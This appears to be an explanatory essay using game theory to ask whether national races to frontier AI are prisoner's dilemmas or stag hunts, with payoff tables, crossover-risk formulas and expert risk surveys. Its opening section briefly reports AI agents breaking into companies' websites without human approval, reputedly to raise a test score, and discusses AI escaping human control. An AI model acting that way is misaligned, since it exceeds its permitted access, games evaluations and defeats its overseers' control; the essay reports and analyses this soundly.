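# Stag Hunt or Prisoner's Dilemma: How Game Theory Describes National Races to Frontier AI

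## The choice between racing and restraint, and the games used to describe it

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, together with the programmes that build them. Companies run most of these programmes, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in the United States and DeepSeek in China. Governments can speed up the work or hold it back through funding, regulation and control over who may buy the best chips. The literature on national races mostly treats the government as the decision-maker.

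Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds human performance in almost every cognitive task. Much of the literature instead discusses artificial general intelligence (AGI), which has a somewhat lower threshold. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a study from the American research organisation RAND, defines AGI as AI that can substitute for human cognition on most or all tasks of economic or military relevance. Most of the definitions in the essays in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) are similar but add some degree of autonomy. The games below work with either term, as long as the states concerned believe that the first to develop the technology will gain a large advantage over all others.

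Loss of control means that an AI system acts against its developers' intentions in a way they cannot stop. Developers train a system rather than writing out its goals, and they have no reliable way yet to check which goals it ended up with. An economics blog post, econlife's *When AI Meets the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026), describes two early signs of trouble. In April 2026, Anthropic's unreleased model Claude Mythos worked out by itself how to exploit security flaws in popular software, and in July, OpenAI's agents broke into several companies' websites without a human go-ahead, reputedly to raise their score on a cybersecurity test. The larger fear is that a system too capable to stop will behave similarly. *The Selfish Moratorium*, from the Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven, argues that a developer who loses control of a superintelligence may have built a new and superior rival when it wanted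 a tool for beating the old one. Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts surveyed more than 550 AI researchers in 2022, and she wrote in TIME a year later that nearly half of them put the chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, at 10 percent or more.

A government whose country could build such systems can race, by pushing development at speed, or show restraint, by holding back under an agreement or by its own choice. Writers define restraint differently. In the RAND model that Abraham and colleagues use, one of two countries is certain to build AGI, and restraint means building it at a normal pace with more attention to risk. In the pause that the KU Leuven essay discusses, nobody builds superintelligence. Mutual restraint has a different value in the two cases, since in the RAND model each country still has an even chance of coming first.

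Suppose two states make this choice at the same time, neither knowing what the other will do. Each then faces four possible outcomes. Game theorists call the value of an outcome to a player its payoff, and they use four letters for the payoffs of one state:

| | The rival restrains | The rival races |
|---|---|---|
| The state restrains | R (the "reward") | S (the "sucker's payoff") |
| The state races | T (the "temptation") | P (the "punishment") |

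The names in brackets are traditional and a little misleading. P is what a state gets when both race, and neither state is punishing the other.

A dominant strategy is a choice that serves a player best whatever the other player does. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of choices in which neither player can gain by changing only its own choice. If both players have a dominant strategy, the two strategies form a Nash equilibrium. A game can also have one or more equilibria in which neither player's choice is dominant, and then a state's best choice depends on what it expects its rival to do.

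### Four games, told apart by the order of the payoffs

In a prisoner's dilemma, T > R > P > S. A nuclear arms race is one example, with numbers from *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026), an essay that a philosophy teacher posted on the forum LessWrong under the name ikaxas. Building the weapons costs a state 1, and a state that has them while its rival has none can take 2 from the rival. In each cell, the first number is A's payoff and the second is B's.

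| | B restrains | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 0, 0 | −2, 1 |
| A builds | 1, −2 | −1, −1 |

If B restrains, A gets 1 by building and 0 by restraining. If B builds, A gets −1 by building and −2 by restraining. Building is therefore A's dominant strategy, and B's by the same reasoning. Both pay for arsenals that gain them nothing, although both would have preferred mutual restraint (the top left cell). Promises do not help, because if B believed A's promise to restrain, B would still do better by building, and A knows this.

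In a stag hunt, also called an assurance game or a trust dilemma, R is greater than T, P is greater than S, and both states prefer mutual restraint to a mutual race. Each restrains if the other does and races if the other races. The same essay applies this structure to the use of nuclear weapons, as opposed to their construction. Both states have arsenals, and enough of each would survive a surprise attack for its owner to retaliate, but the attack would destroy part of the arsenal and so weaken the retaliation.

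| | B holds fire | B fires |
|---|---|---|
| A holds fire | 0, 0 | −5, −2 |
| A fires | −2, −5 | −4, −4 |

A state that fires on a peaceful rival suffers retaliation and ends at −2, which is worse than the 0 it would get by staying at peace. A state that expects an attack loses 4 if it fires and 5 if it waits. Neither choice is dominant, and the game has two Nash equilibria, peace and mutual attack. Both sides prefer peace, but a state has a reason to fire if it comes to believe the other is about to.

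In both the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt, P is greater than S, so a state does better to race if its rival races. The games differ in how T compares with R, which determines whether a state does better to race when its rival holds back. S, the payoff to a state that loses the race to its rival, has no part in that comparison, though it gets most of the attention in public debate. A worse S makes a nervous state quicker to race in a stag hunt, but it does not turn the game into a prisoner's dilemma.

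In a harmony game R is above T and S is above P, so restraint is the best choice whatever the rival does. The nuclear example becomes a harmony game if a first strike cannot weaken the reply at all, because firing then gains nothing even for a state that expects to be attacked. In the opposite case, deadlock, both states prefer a mutual race to mutual restraint, and the order is T, P, R, S from best to worst. *A Theory of International AI Coordination* (2018), an essay in the *Yale Review of International Studies*, notes that self-interest and mutual benefit do not conflict in a deadlock, and both sides race because both want to. The essay also considers chicken, in which a mutual race is the worst outcome and each state would rather give way if its rival races. Its author expects that game to be rare in technology development, where states get repeated chances to coordinate.

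These games are all defined by their payoffs, not by how the players act. Two states racing as fast as they can may therefore be in a prisoner's dilemma, a deadlock, or a stag hunt in which cooperation failed.

### Where the two models come from

The mathematicians Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised the prisoner's dilemma at RAND in 1950, and another mathematician, Albert Tucker, later named it. In the standard story, the police question two suspects separately. Each does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both would do better if they both kept silent than if they both betrayed.

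The stag hunt is much older. In his *Discourse on Inequality* (1755), Jean-Jacques Rousseau imagined hunters who can catch a stag only if all of them keep to their posts, while any one of them can leave and catch a hare alone.

In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, the political scientist Robert Jervis (1978) used both games to model relations between states. He began by asking why the hunt in Rousseau's story can fail even though every hunter likes stag best. A hunter may fear that another does not understand the situation, cannot resist a rabbit, or doubts a third hunter. Voicing these fears makes matters worse because it gives the others reason to doubt the speaker. States face further problems that hunters do not. No government can bind its successors, so a partner that sincerely wants restraint today may not want it in ten years. Many of the things a state does to make itself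 safer also make others less safe, which is the "security dilemma" of the title.

Jervis suggests five ways to encourage cooperation in either game: increasing the benefits of mutual restraint, reducing the harm to a state that restrains alone, reducing the gain from exploiting a restrained rival, making a mutual race worse for both sides, and strengthening each side's expectation that the other will cooperate. Strengthening that expectation may be enough by itself in a stag hunt, but it does little in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, where racing is the better choice whatever the rival does.

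Jervis also found an early example of this reasoning in a 1903 British army memorandum about railways near the border of Persia and Afghanistan. The memorandum ranked three outcomes: Britain builds a line alone, Russia builds one alone, or both do. It favoured building because Britain would be no worse off than at present if both built, apart from the expense, but much worse off if Russia built alone. The memorandum left out the case in which neither builds, and Jervis remarked that this strongly biased the analysis.

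### Two readings of the AI race

Much of the public argument about AI has the same structure as that memorandum. James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank in Washington, objected in 2025 that a moratorium on superintelligence would "hand an enormous advantage to China". Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, holds that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts this point but doubts much of the rest of Amodei's case. An article in China-US Focus, a commentary site on US-China relations, describes AI governance as a prisoner's dilemma in which Washington's turn from regulation to rapid development serves American interests at the possible expense of China and others.

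The claim that one side cannot stop while the other continues means only that P is above S, which is also true in a stag hunt. A stag hunter who does not trust his companion could believe this and still fear that AI could escape human control, though Bauschard sees a contradiction when Amodei expresses both views in one essay. In a prisoner's dilemma, a state would also want to race even if it knew its rival had stopped. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that states are in this position. He thought any government that takes AI seriously enough to fear it would also see that a lead of months could become permanent, so the temptation to break out of a treaty would be too great for the treaty to last.

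Many later replies derive from Grace (2022), *Let's think about slowing down AI*, which describes three games. In the "arms race", building costs one unit and the better-armed side takes ten from the other, which is a prisoner's dilemma. In the "suicide race", any building destroys everything, so everyone loses ten and a builder also loses the cost of building. Nobody has a reason to build, even against a rival who does, which makes it a harmony game in the terms used here. In the third game, there is a 50 percent chance of destruction if anyone builds. A lone builder's expected payoff is −1 and the abstaining state's is −10. If both build, each expects −6, and if neither does, each keeps 0. Each side now wants to do whatever the other does, which makes it a stag hunt. Grace stressed that she had made the numbers up. She argued that a substantial danger of ruin changes the game, and that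 people who say "arms race" have usually not checked which game they are in.

Hunter Ash, a commentator who describes himself as very far from the AI safety camp, argued against the comparison with nuclear weapons in 2026. A state can build a bomb without using it, and deterrence depends on that difference. Under the safety camp's assumptions, building AGI is the same as using it, so a state that held back has nothing to retaliate with if its rival builds in secret and succeeds. Ash concluded that restraint could make sense only if the probability of catastrophe were well above one half. In the model by ikaxas, the danger of losing control deters states as retaliation does between nuclear powers, because the state that moves first faces that danger whether or not anyone strikes back. The probability of catastrophe needed to justify restraint depends on how bad a catastrophe is compared with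 how good a victory is, and it can be far below one half. Ash is still right about secret building, but a state that fears it has a problem of trust and detection, which every stag hunt has.

Babic and Wong (2026), in *Countries must move beyond seeing AI as a race*, also describe a stag hunt, but their stag is commercial development that benefits both countries and the avoidance of mistakes, such as an escalation that starts when one side overestimates the other. They argue for a higher R, whereas Grace argues for a lower T. A government that dismisses the risk of losing control of AI could accept their argument, but it would also have to believe that the joint gains exceed whatever it could win by pulling ahead, which Babic and Wong do little to show. Abraham and colleagues, despite their title, commit to neither game. Their model produces a prisoner's dilemma when the gain from moving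 first outweighs the shared harm from a dangerous AGI, and a coordination game of the stag hunt type when it does not.

By late 2026 the cooperative reading had reached mainstream foreign-policy writing. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, call mutual restraint the rational choice for each state. But each state can choose only its own restraint, and Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, states the missing condition that each side needs enough confidence that the other is constrained too.

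A negotiator needs different instruments for the two games. In a prisoner's dilemma, a government that learns from inspectors that its rival has stopped only learns that now is the best time to race. Somebody has to change the payoffs, either with a side payment, which a state receives on condition that it restrains, or with a penalty. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, proposes a threat of this kind. He argues that the United States should be ready to threaten China with what he calls throttling, and to give the throttling up in exchange for a mutual deal on the pace of AI development, because China will not accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place. In a stag hunt, the inspectors' report can be enough, because a government that believes it has no wish to race. Such a government needs assurance, meaning anything that raises its justified confidence that others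 are restraining. If it gets money instead, it may still race out of fear. A government that wants to win and gets only inspections will sign the treaty and look for a way around it.

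## How the risk of catastrophe decides which game is being played

A negotiator deciding whether to pay a rival or reassure it needs to know whether T is above R. That depends partly on the danger of losing control, because a state that races while its rival holds back will come first, but possibly with a system it cannot control. In *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, the August 2026 essay quoted above, ikaxas works out how large this danger has to be before the temptation to race alone disappears.

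### The crossover risk

The calculation uses three quantities. V is what a state gains by winning the race with a system it controls, K is the harm from a catastrophe in which the winner loses control, and q is the probability that racing causes such a catastrophe. Ikaxas adds some simplifying assumptions. If neither state builds superintelligence, nothing changes, so R is 0. The first superintelligence can defeat or prevent any later one, so only the first has to be safe, and two racers create no more danger than one. The loser loses as much as the winner gains. If both race, each has an even chance of coming first.

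A state that races alone gets V with probability 1 − q and suffers K with probability q, so its expected payoff is

T = (1 − q)V − qK

The game is a stag hunt if this is less than 0, the payoff from mutual restraint. That happens when qK is greater than (1 − q)V, which rearranges to

q > V / (V + K)

The value on the right is the crossover risk. Below it the game is a prisoner's dilemma, and above it a stag hunt.

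The running example uses V = 1 and K = 9, which makes the crossover risk 10 percent. The table shows one state's expected payoffs above and below that level.

| | Formula | q = 5% | q = 15% |
|---|---|---|---|
| T (races alone) | (1 − q)V − qK | 0.50 | −0.50 |
| R (both restrain) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| P (both race) | −qK | −0.45 | −1.35 |
| S (restrains alone) | −(1 − q)V − qK | −1.40 | −2.20 |

P, the payoff when both states race, leaves out V, the value of winning, because a state that wins half the time and loses half the time breaks even, apart from the danger. S, the payoff to a state that holds back while its rival races, includes the danger because the rival's mistake would ruin both states.

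At a 5 percent risk of catastrophe, a state whose rival restrains gets 0.95 − 0.45 = 0.50 by racing, which is better than the 0 it would get by also restraining. If the rival races, racing yields −0.45 and restraining yields −1.40. Each state therefore races whatever the other does, and both end up at −0.45 when they could have had 0. At 15 percent, a lone racer still has an 85 percent chance of winning, but the expected loss from catastrophe exceeds the expected gain from winning, for a payoff of 0.85 − 1.35 = −0.50. A state would therefore rather restrain if its rival does. It would still race against a racing rival, because −1.35 is better than −2.20.

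The crossover depends only on the ratio of K to V. If a catastrophe is as bad as victory is good, the crossover is 50 percent. If it is 9 times as bad, the crossover is 10 percent, and if it is 99 times as bad, 1 percent. Ikaxas considers 9 a conservative ratio and 99 a plausible one, since a catastrophe here means that humans permanently lose control of the future and probably die out.

### Why the pain of losing drops out

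The crossover formula does not include how bad it is to lose the race, because it compares only T with R, and a state cannot lose to a rival that is not racing. If the payoff for losing is −3 instead of −1, then at q = 5 percent T is still 0.50 and R is still 0, while P falls to −1.40 and S to −3.30. The order of the payoffs does not change, so the game is still a prisoner's dilemma. At 15 percent, P is −2.20 and S is −3.90, and the game is still a stag hunt.

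In the stag hunt, the greater pain only makes a nervous state more likely to race. At a 15 percent risk of catastrophe, a state that holds back while its rival races now does 1.70 worse than if it had raced too, up from 0.85.

In practice the two values tend to move together. People who think defeat would be terrible usually think so because the winner could dominate everybody else, which also makes victory look valuable. Leopold Aschenbrenner's warning that a country months behind might stay behind forever implies that a country months ahead might stay ahead forever. That raises V, and V does affect which game is being played. The result from ikaxas rules out only arguments that rest entirely on how bad losing would be.

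### RAND's model, in which somebody builds AGI anyway

In the single-round model by Abraham and colleagues, one of two countries is certain to build AGI, and each chooses only between a normal and an accelerated pace. The first to build it receives a payoff of A. The other receives B, which is smaller but still positive because that country can adopt the technology later. At equal speeds, each has a 50 percent chance of coming first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to x. If either accelerates, both countries' payoffs fall by c, which represents the harm from misuse, loss of control and war between great powers.

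Suppose the rival keeps to the normal pace. A country that also does so expects 0.5A + 0.5B. If it accelerates, it expects (1 − x)A + xB − c. Acceleration is the better choice when

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

The game is a prisoner's dilemma when the increase in the country's chance of coming first, multiplied by the value of coming first, exceeds c, and a stag hunt when c is larger.

Let A = 100, B = 40 and x = 0.3. Acceleration then raises a country's chance of coming first from 50 to 70 percent, and the gain is 0.2 × 60 = 12.

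| | c = 8 | c = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| T (accelerates alone) | 74 | 62 |
| R (both at normal pace) | 70 | 70 |
| P (both accelerate) | 62 | 50 |
| S (normal pace alone) | 50 | 38 |

With c = 8 the game is a prisoner's dilemma, since 74 is above 70. With c = 20 it is a stag hunt.

The total value of AGI does not affect this result. If A and B both rose by 1,000, the gain from acceleration would still be 12. Forecasts that AI will add trillions of dollars to the world economy therefore can't show which game the countries are in, unless they include an estimate of how much more of that money would go to the country that comes first.

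How much speed improves the odds of winning matters a good deal, but ikaxas's model leaves this out because a lone racer always wins in it. If x is 0.4, acceleration gains only 6, and even c = 8 is enough for a stag hunt. If x is 0.1, it gains 24, and the game with c = 20 becomes a prisoner's dilemma. Abraham and colleagues note that speed might help less than their model assumes, because minor accidents could turn the public against AI and stall the country that hurried.

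The model treats c as a fixed sum, but one can read it as a probability multiplied by a harm. If the harm were 200, the crossover would come at a risk of 12/200, or 6 percent. The reading is a little strained for extinction, because the winner in this model collects A and then pays for the catastrophe, while a country that no longer exists collects nothing. Ikaxas's formula handles that case better. RAND's is the better fit for damage that a winner would survive. Both compare what a state gains by racing against a restrained rival with the harm that its racing adds. (Abraham and colleagues also study a version with many rounds, in which the returns from ordinary AI progress matter too.)

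### Arguments for a higher threshold

Hunter Ash claimed that restraint makes sense only if the probability of catastrophe is well above 50 percent. The formula gives a threshold of exactly 50 percent when K equals V, and 75 percent when victory is three times as good as the catastrophe is bad. Ash said he was arguing within the safety camp's own assumptions, but that camp does not think extinction is only a third as bad as victory is good.

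A more charitable reading is that Ash was comparing P with S. His example is a rival that builds in secret and succeeds, and a state that expects this is choosing between those two payoffs. In the running example, a threshold of 50 percent is correct for a state that is 89 percent sure its rival will race. His figure therefore depends on how much a state distrusts its rival. It could be right for a particular government at a particular time, but it gives no reason to think that the government would race against a rival it trusted.

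A better objection, from a reader of ikaxas's essay, is that V might be larger than K. Extinction kills everyone alive, but victory could mean shaping the whole future according to the winner's values. An ageing leader might also have a selfish reason to value victory more, since a superintelligence built soon might let them live for a very long time instead of dying of old age. If V is 4 and K is 1, the crossover is 80 percent, and almost no estimate of the danger would be high enough to make such a leader hold back. Ikaxas replied that government decision-makers are not taking life extension into account, though the heads of AI companies might be. The reader answered that governments will start to do so at about the same time as they start to take extinction seriously, since both follow from taking superintelligence seriously. This seems right as far as it goes, so greater belief in the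 power of AI need not make restraint more attractive.

Restraint also means forgoing benefits that ikaxas's assumptions leave out. V there is only what the winner takes from the loser, but a controllable superintelligence might also cure diseases and raise incomes in both countries. Suppose this is worth 0.5 to each, whoever wins. Winning is then worth 1.5 and losing −0.5, and the crossover rises to 1.5/10.5, about 14 percent. Below a risk of about 5 percent, the game is a deadlock rather than a prisoner's dilemma, and neither side would want a treaty.

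Much depends on whether restraint means giving up those benefits or waiting for them. When mutual restraint has its own value R, the crossover is (V − R)/(V + K). If a pause only delays the cures and the growth, and a state values the delayed benefits at 0.4 instead of 0.5, the crossover returns to about 10.5 percent and the deadlock disappears at any realistic risk. A permanent ban and a ten-year pause can therefore put the same two states in different games. For a selfish leader, though, even a ten-year pause may mean giving up the benefits, because he may not be around to receive them.

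### A smaller prize and a second source of danger

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, arrive at a stag hunt mainly by questioning the value of winning the race. They start from the payoffs that an advocate of racing would accept and revise them in three steps. The numbers are meant only to rank the outcomes.

| | T | R | P | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The case for racing | 4 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
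| A mutual race raises the risk of catastrophe | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| The winner may not dominate the loser | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Cooperation brings benefits of its own | 3 | 5 | 1 | 0 |

The catastrophe step leaves the game a prisoner's dilemma because it lowers only P, the payoff when both states race. Limiting the danger to that case is strange, since a state that races alone may feel less hurried but can still lose control of what it builds. If the danger also lowered T, the payoff for racing alone, by 1, then T would fall to 2 once the doubts about the prize were included. That is below R at 3, so the game would be a stag hunt even without extra benefits from cooperation.

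Their doubts about the prize concern what strategists call a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to dominate every other state. A state might need to be many steps ahead to gain one, and rivals have ways to prevent that. They can steal the weights of a leading model (the numbers that make up a trained system), since AI companies cannot currently keep out a determined and well-funded state. They can also sabotage or bomb data centres. The winner must also keep control of its own system, which gets harder if AI systems begin to improve each other quickly. In the running example, halving V to 0.5 lowers the crossover from 10 percent to about 5 percent.

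*Why AGI is not like climate change* (2025), a blog post, takes the opposite view and compares AGI with overfishing. Overfishing starts as a prisoner's dilemma, but an empty sea benefits nobody, so the reward for cheating shrinks until cooperation is the better choice. AI does not run out in this way. A first mover's lead may grow with time, and the contest may have only one decisive round. The post adds that the prize does not have to be real, because governments act on what they believe. It also concedes that if racers are likely to lose control, the payoff from racing alone collapses and the game moves toward a stag hunt. The post and ikaxas therefore agree about the structure but differ over whether governments will come to believe that q is high, which the post suggests will take evidence and persuasion.

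Racing may look better than it is because ikaxas assumes that only the first superintelligence matters. Under that assumption, a second racer adds no danger, so P is above S for every q below 100 percent and a state would always race against a racing rival. Suppose instead that each racer has its own independent chance q of losing control, and that either failure ruins both states. At q = 15 percent, the chance of at least one failure in a mutual race is 1 − 0.85², about 28 percent. P falls to −2.50, which is worse than S at −2.20. The state now does better to stay out even though its rival races, so the game is a harmony game. In the running example this happens at any q above about 11 percent, so the game is a stag hunt only when q is between 10 and 11 percent.

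Ikaxas acknowledged in a reply to a reader that harmony could cover the whole upper range of risk under this kind of assumption. Two failures are probably not independent, though, because rival laboratories use similar methods and would tend to make similar mistakes. A second racer would therefore add less danger than calculated. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on whether a state should race against a rival that is certain to race, partly because extinction may be much worse than a rival's dominance, so even a small added risk could outweigh the benefit of not losing the race.

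### What experts estimate the risk to be

In these models, q is the probability of catastrophe if a race takes place. Nobody can measure it, because no race to superintelligence has been completed. The available figures are opinions, gathered in different ways and usually in answer to a slightly different question.

The largest set comes from a 2023 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues. It put several versions of the question to 2,778 AI researchers, who could answer with any number. In one version, 1,321 of them gave the probability that future AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports a median answer of 5 percent and a mean of 16.2 percent, with the middle 90 percent of answers between 0 and 70 percent.

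With K at 9 times V, a government that trusted the median researcher would be in a prisoner's dilemma, while one that used the mean would be in a stag hunt. One argument for the mean is that expected payoffs change in proportion to q, so a government that gave each researcher equal weight would get the same result as if q were 16.2 percent. But a minority with very high answers pulls the mean up, and a government may have reasons to discount them. A government that prefers the median is still in a stag hunt if a catastrophe is more than 19 times as bad as victory is good, and many people would say that of extinction.

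The survey question also differs from q. It covers every way AI might ruin humanity, sets no time limit, and includes futures in which governments slow down. A researcher who expects governments to act in time could answer 5 percent and still think an unrestrained race would be much more dangerous. Another version of the question is a little closer to q because it assumes that somebody has developed AI that outperforms humans at all tasks. According to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), 38 percent of respondents to that version gave at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome such as extinction. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) puts the share at 37.8 to 51.4 percent. So more than a third of these researchers, and perhaps half, gave estimates at or above the crossover in the running example.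 The answers are also three years old, and AI has changed a great deal since.

The newest figures do little to narrow the range for q. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports a new survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development, but that policy view is compatible with a wide range of values for q. Kauk put the 2023 question to 241 language models in November 2026, and their median answer was 10 percent, the same as the crossover in the running example. This is weak evidence, because the models were trained on human writing about AI risk, probably including the published surveys, and 18 percent of their explanations referred to surveys, experts or forecasters. Kauk does not regard the answers as independent judgments.

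People who work on AI often give higher estimates. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects several from the autumn of 2026. Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, put the chance of extinction within a decade at more than 10 percent. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, said about 50 percent without naming a period. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70 percent within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Only Williams's estimate is conditional on everyone continuing to race, which is similar to the condition in the models.

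*Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) lists better-known people's estimates of the risk. Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks underlies modern AI, said 10 to 20 percent in August 2026. Dario Amodei has said 10 to 25 percent and Elon Musk about 20. Yann LeCun, another pioneer of the field, considers the danger much less likely than a nuclear holocaust, while the safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy puts it at 99.99 percent. Some mean extinction, and others mean the collapse of civilisation or a loss of control over society. Hinton told CNN that anyone who gives such a number is "really just making a wild guess".

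Estimates also depend on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) asked people attending a Harvard event on the subject almost the same question as the 2023 survey. Their median answer before the event was about 50 percent, ten times the researchers' median. People who publicly volunteer estimates are self-selected in a similar way, so a list of famous estimates is a poor guide to what the field as a whole believes.

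Some high risk estimates concern much smaller disasters. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is a Delphi study, in which a panel of experts answers the same questions over several rounds. Its 272 experts estimated at least a 10 percent chance of catastrophic harm within five years from each of 18 kinds of AI risk, if present trends continue. But a catastrophe in this study can mean a million deaths or a loss of 100 billion dollars. A government that wants to win the race might readily accept a 10 percent chance of losing 100 billion dollars. Estimates like these should be paired with a smaller K, which raises the crossover.

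Part of the problem may be a lack of theory as well as data. AI companies have begun to pursue recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs a better successor, which then designs a better one. Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, argues that nobody yet has a clear framework for thinking about how this would turn out.

Governments will therefore disagree about q, and the lower estimate decides the outcome. Suppose one government in the running example believes the risk is 15 percent and the other believes it is 5 percent. The second will race whatever the first does. The first would prefer mutual restraint, but it can see that its rival will race, so it races too, since racing gives it −1.35 and restraint gives it −2.20. Abraham and colleagues avoid this case by assuming that both countries hold the same view of the risks, and they list this among their model's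 limitations. Trust alone is enough only if both governments put the risk above their own crossover and each knows that the other does.

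## Whether an AI accident harms the developing state or the whole world

The calculations so far have mostly assumed a shared risk, which strikes every state whoever caused it. A private risk strikes only the state that develops the system. The distinction does not change the crossover risk, because a state that races alone suffers the catastrophe either way, so T and R stay the same. It matters when the rival is racing, because the state must then compare P with S, and the result depends on whether holding back would protect it.

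### When one racer is enough to endanger everybody

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* assumes that a single racer creates the whole danger, so a state facing a racing rival has the same expected loss from catastrophe, qK, whether it races (P) or holds back (S). Racing is therefore better by (1 − q)V, or 0.85 at a 15 percent risk. If the catastrophe were a hundred times worse, with K = 900, the state would get −135 by racing and −135.85 by holding back, and the difference would still be 0.85.

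The finance scholar David Tan built a model around this cancellation in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025). Two states are developing AGI, and either can deploy it at any moment. The first to deploy, the leader, takes nearly the whole prize. The AGI is more likely to be safe the longer the states have worked on safety before deployment. If it is unsafe, leader and follower both suffer the full harm of the catastrophe. In the notation above, with I for the cost of deployment, the leader expects (1 − q)V − qK − I and the follower expects −qK.

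A state would rather lead than follow once the prize V is above I/(1 − q), which does not depend on K. It expects to gain from deploying, compared with a world in which nobody deploys, only once V is above (I + qK)/(1 − q). Tan calls the range between these two values the "suicide region". A state there deploys even though it expects a loss, because it expects a larger loss if its rival deploys first.

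Take q = 15 percent, K = 9 and I = 0.1. The region then runs from a prize of about 0.12 to one of about 1.71, so V = 1 lies inside it. The leader expects −0.60 and the follower −1.35. If K rises to 90, the upper edge moves to 16 and the lower edge stays put, so a worse catastrophe makes the region wider. (Two formulas in the paper contain slips, one of them a reversed sign, but the thresholds are right and so is the widening.)

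Tan contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, where a state avoids war by holding its fire, so a more destructive war is a stronger deterrent. Holding back from AGI does not protect a state if its rival deploys an unsafe system. He concludes that voluntary pause agreements are unlikely to work. He also expects little from a "warning shot", a limited AI disaster that frightens governments, because it would raise their estimate of a harm they face whether or not they hold back.

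### What the cancellation does and does not imply

The upper edge of the suicide region marks the same boundary as the crossover risk, because if deployment costs nothing, V is below qK/(1 − q) exactly when q is above V/(V + K). Two states in the suicide region are therefore in a stag hunt. As K grows, the region widens and the crossover risk falls for the same reason. A larger catastrophe gives more pairs of states a reason both to destroy themselves out of mistrust and to keep a treaty they trust.

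Tan finds only the bad equilibrium because his model starts after the race has begun. He acknowledges this when he compares it with the model by Abraham and colleagues, who study the choice before a race. In Tan's model, the rival's acceleration is "the default rather than a strategic choice to be deterred". That may fairly describe the situation of a government with no hope of stopping its rival, but the model assumes the rival can't be stopped, so it can't be evidence for that claim.

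Tan's objection that voluntary agreements leave the payoffs unchanged therefore fails inside the suicide region, where an agreement only has to change what each state expects of the other. Tan accepts something close to this when he later discusses monitoring. He expects the leading state to put safety first if reliable monitoring shows that its rival will be unable to deploy for a long time. He expects the problem to return near the end of the race, when a lagging state that sees its rival about to deploy might rush out an unsafe system of its own.

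The argument about warning shots has the same gap. A disaster that makes K look worse changes nothing for a state that is certain its rival will race. But if the disaster persuades both governments that q is 15 percent rather than 5 percent, the running example changes from a prisoner's dilemma to a stag hunt, and a treaty that was unstable could hold.

Timing matters too. Tan compares leading with following at a single moment, so a state that waits gives nobody more time. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) drops that assumption in a model of two firms, which Fudenberg and Koh think might also apply to the United States and China. Safety research advances at a steady rate, and the danger depends on how far the leading firm's AI is ahead of that research. A leader that slows down gets a safer period until its rival catches up. When the danger is high enough, that period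 is worth more than the lost lead, and all-out racing by both firms is no longer an equilibrium. When the danger is low, all-out racing is the only equilibrium. In between, the firms may end up racing or pacing themselves. The trailing firm's speed does not affect the danger as long as it trails, so it gets no such benefit from slowing down, and the cancellation holds for that firm.

The model also starts by assuming that both states' systems are equally safe, but Tan relaxes this assumption. Suppose a state believes that its own system has a 10 percent chance of disaster and its rival's has 15 percent. K then re-enters the comparison and favors racing. By going first, the state spares everyone 5 percentage points of risk, worth 0.45 when K is 9. Tan calls this the "saviour premium". It grows with K, so a government that fears catastrophe more has a stronger reason to race, provided it believes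 its own system is safer. Both governments can believe this at once, although at most one can be right.

The same arithmetic works in the other direction, though he does not pursue this. In the running example, a state whose own system had a 35 percent chance of disaster would expect a payoff of −2.50 from deploying first and −2.20 from losing to a rival whose system had a 15 percent chance, so it should let the rival win.

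### When a second racer adds to the danger

Now suppose one racer brings a 15 percent risk of catastrophe and two bring 25 percent. A state that holds back while its rival races still gets −2.20, while a state that joins the race gets −0.25 × 9 = −2.25. It therefore does better to stay out, even though it will lose the race if there is no catastrophe. Racing while the rival holds back still gives T = −0.50, which is worse than mutual restraint, so the game is a harmony game.

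In general, the added risk multiplied by K must exceed (1 − q)V, where q is the risk with one racer. In the running example, the second racer must add more than 9.4 percentage points of risk. If K were 99, less than one point would be enough. K matters only when the state's own programme adds to the risk.

Each programme might lose control separately, as in the example of independent failures above. Racing might also make every programme more dangerous. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that a race would leave less time for the alignment problem (getting an AI system to pursue the goals its developers intend), draw money and people away from safety research, and make it harder for the United States and China to work on safety together. Those effects depend largely on having a rival. Nobody knows how many percentage points they add to the risk, and the 10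 in the example is invented.

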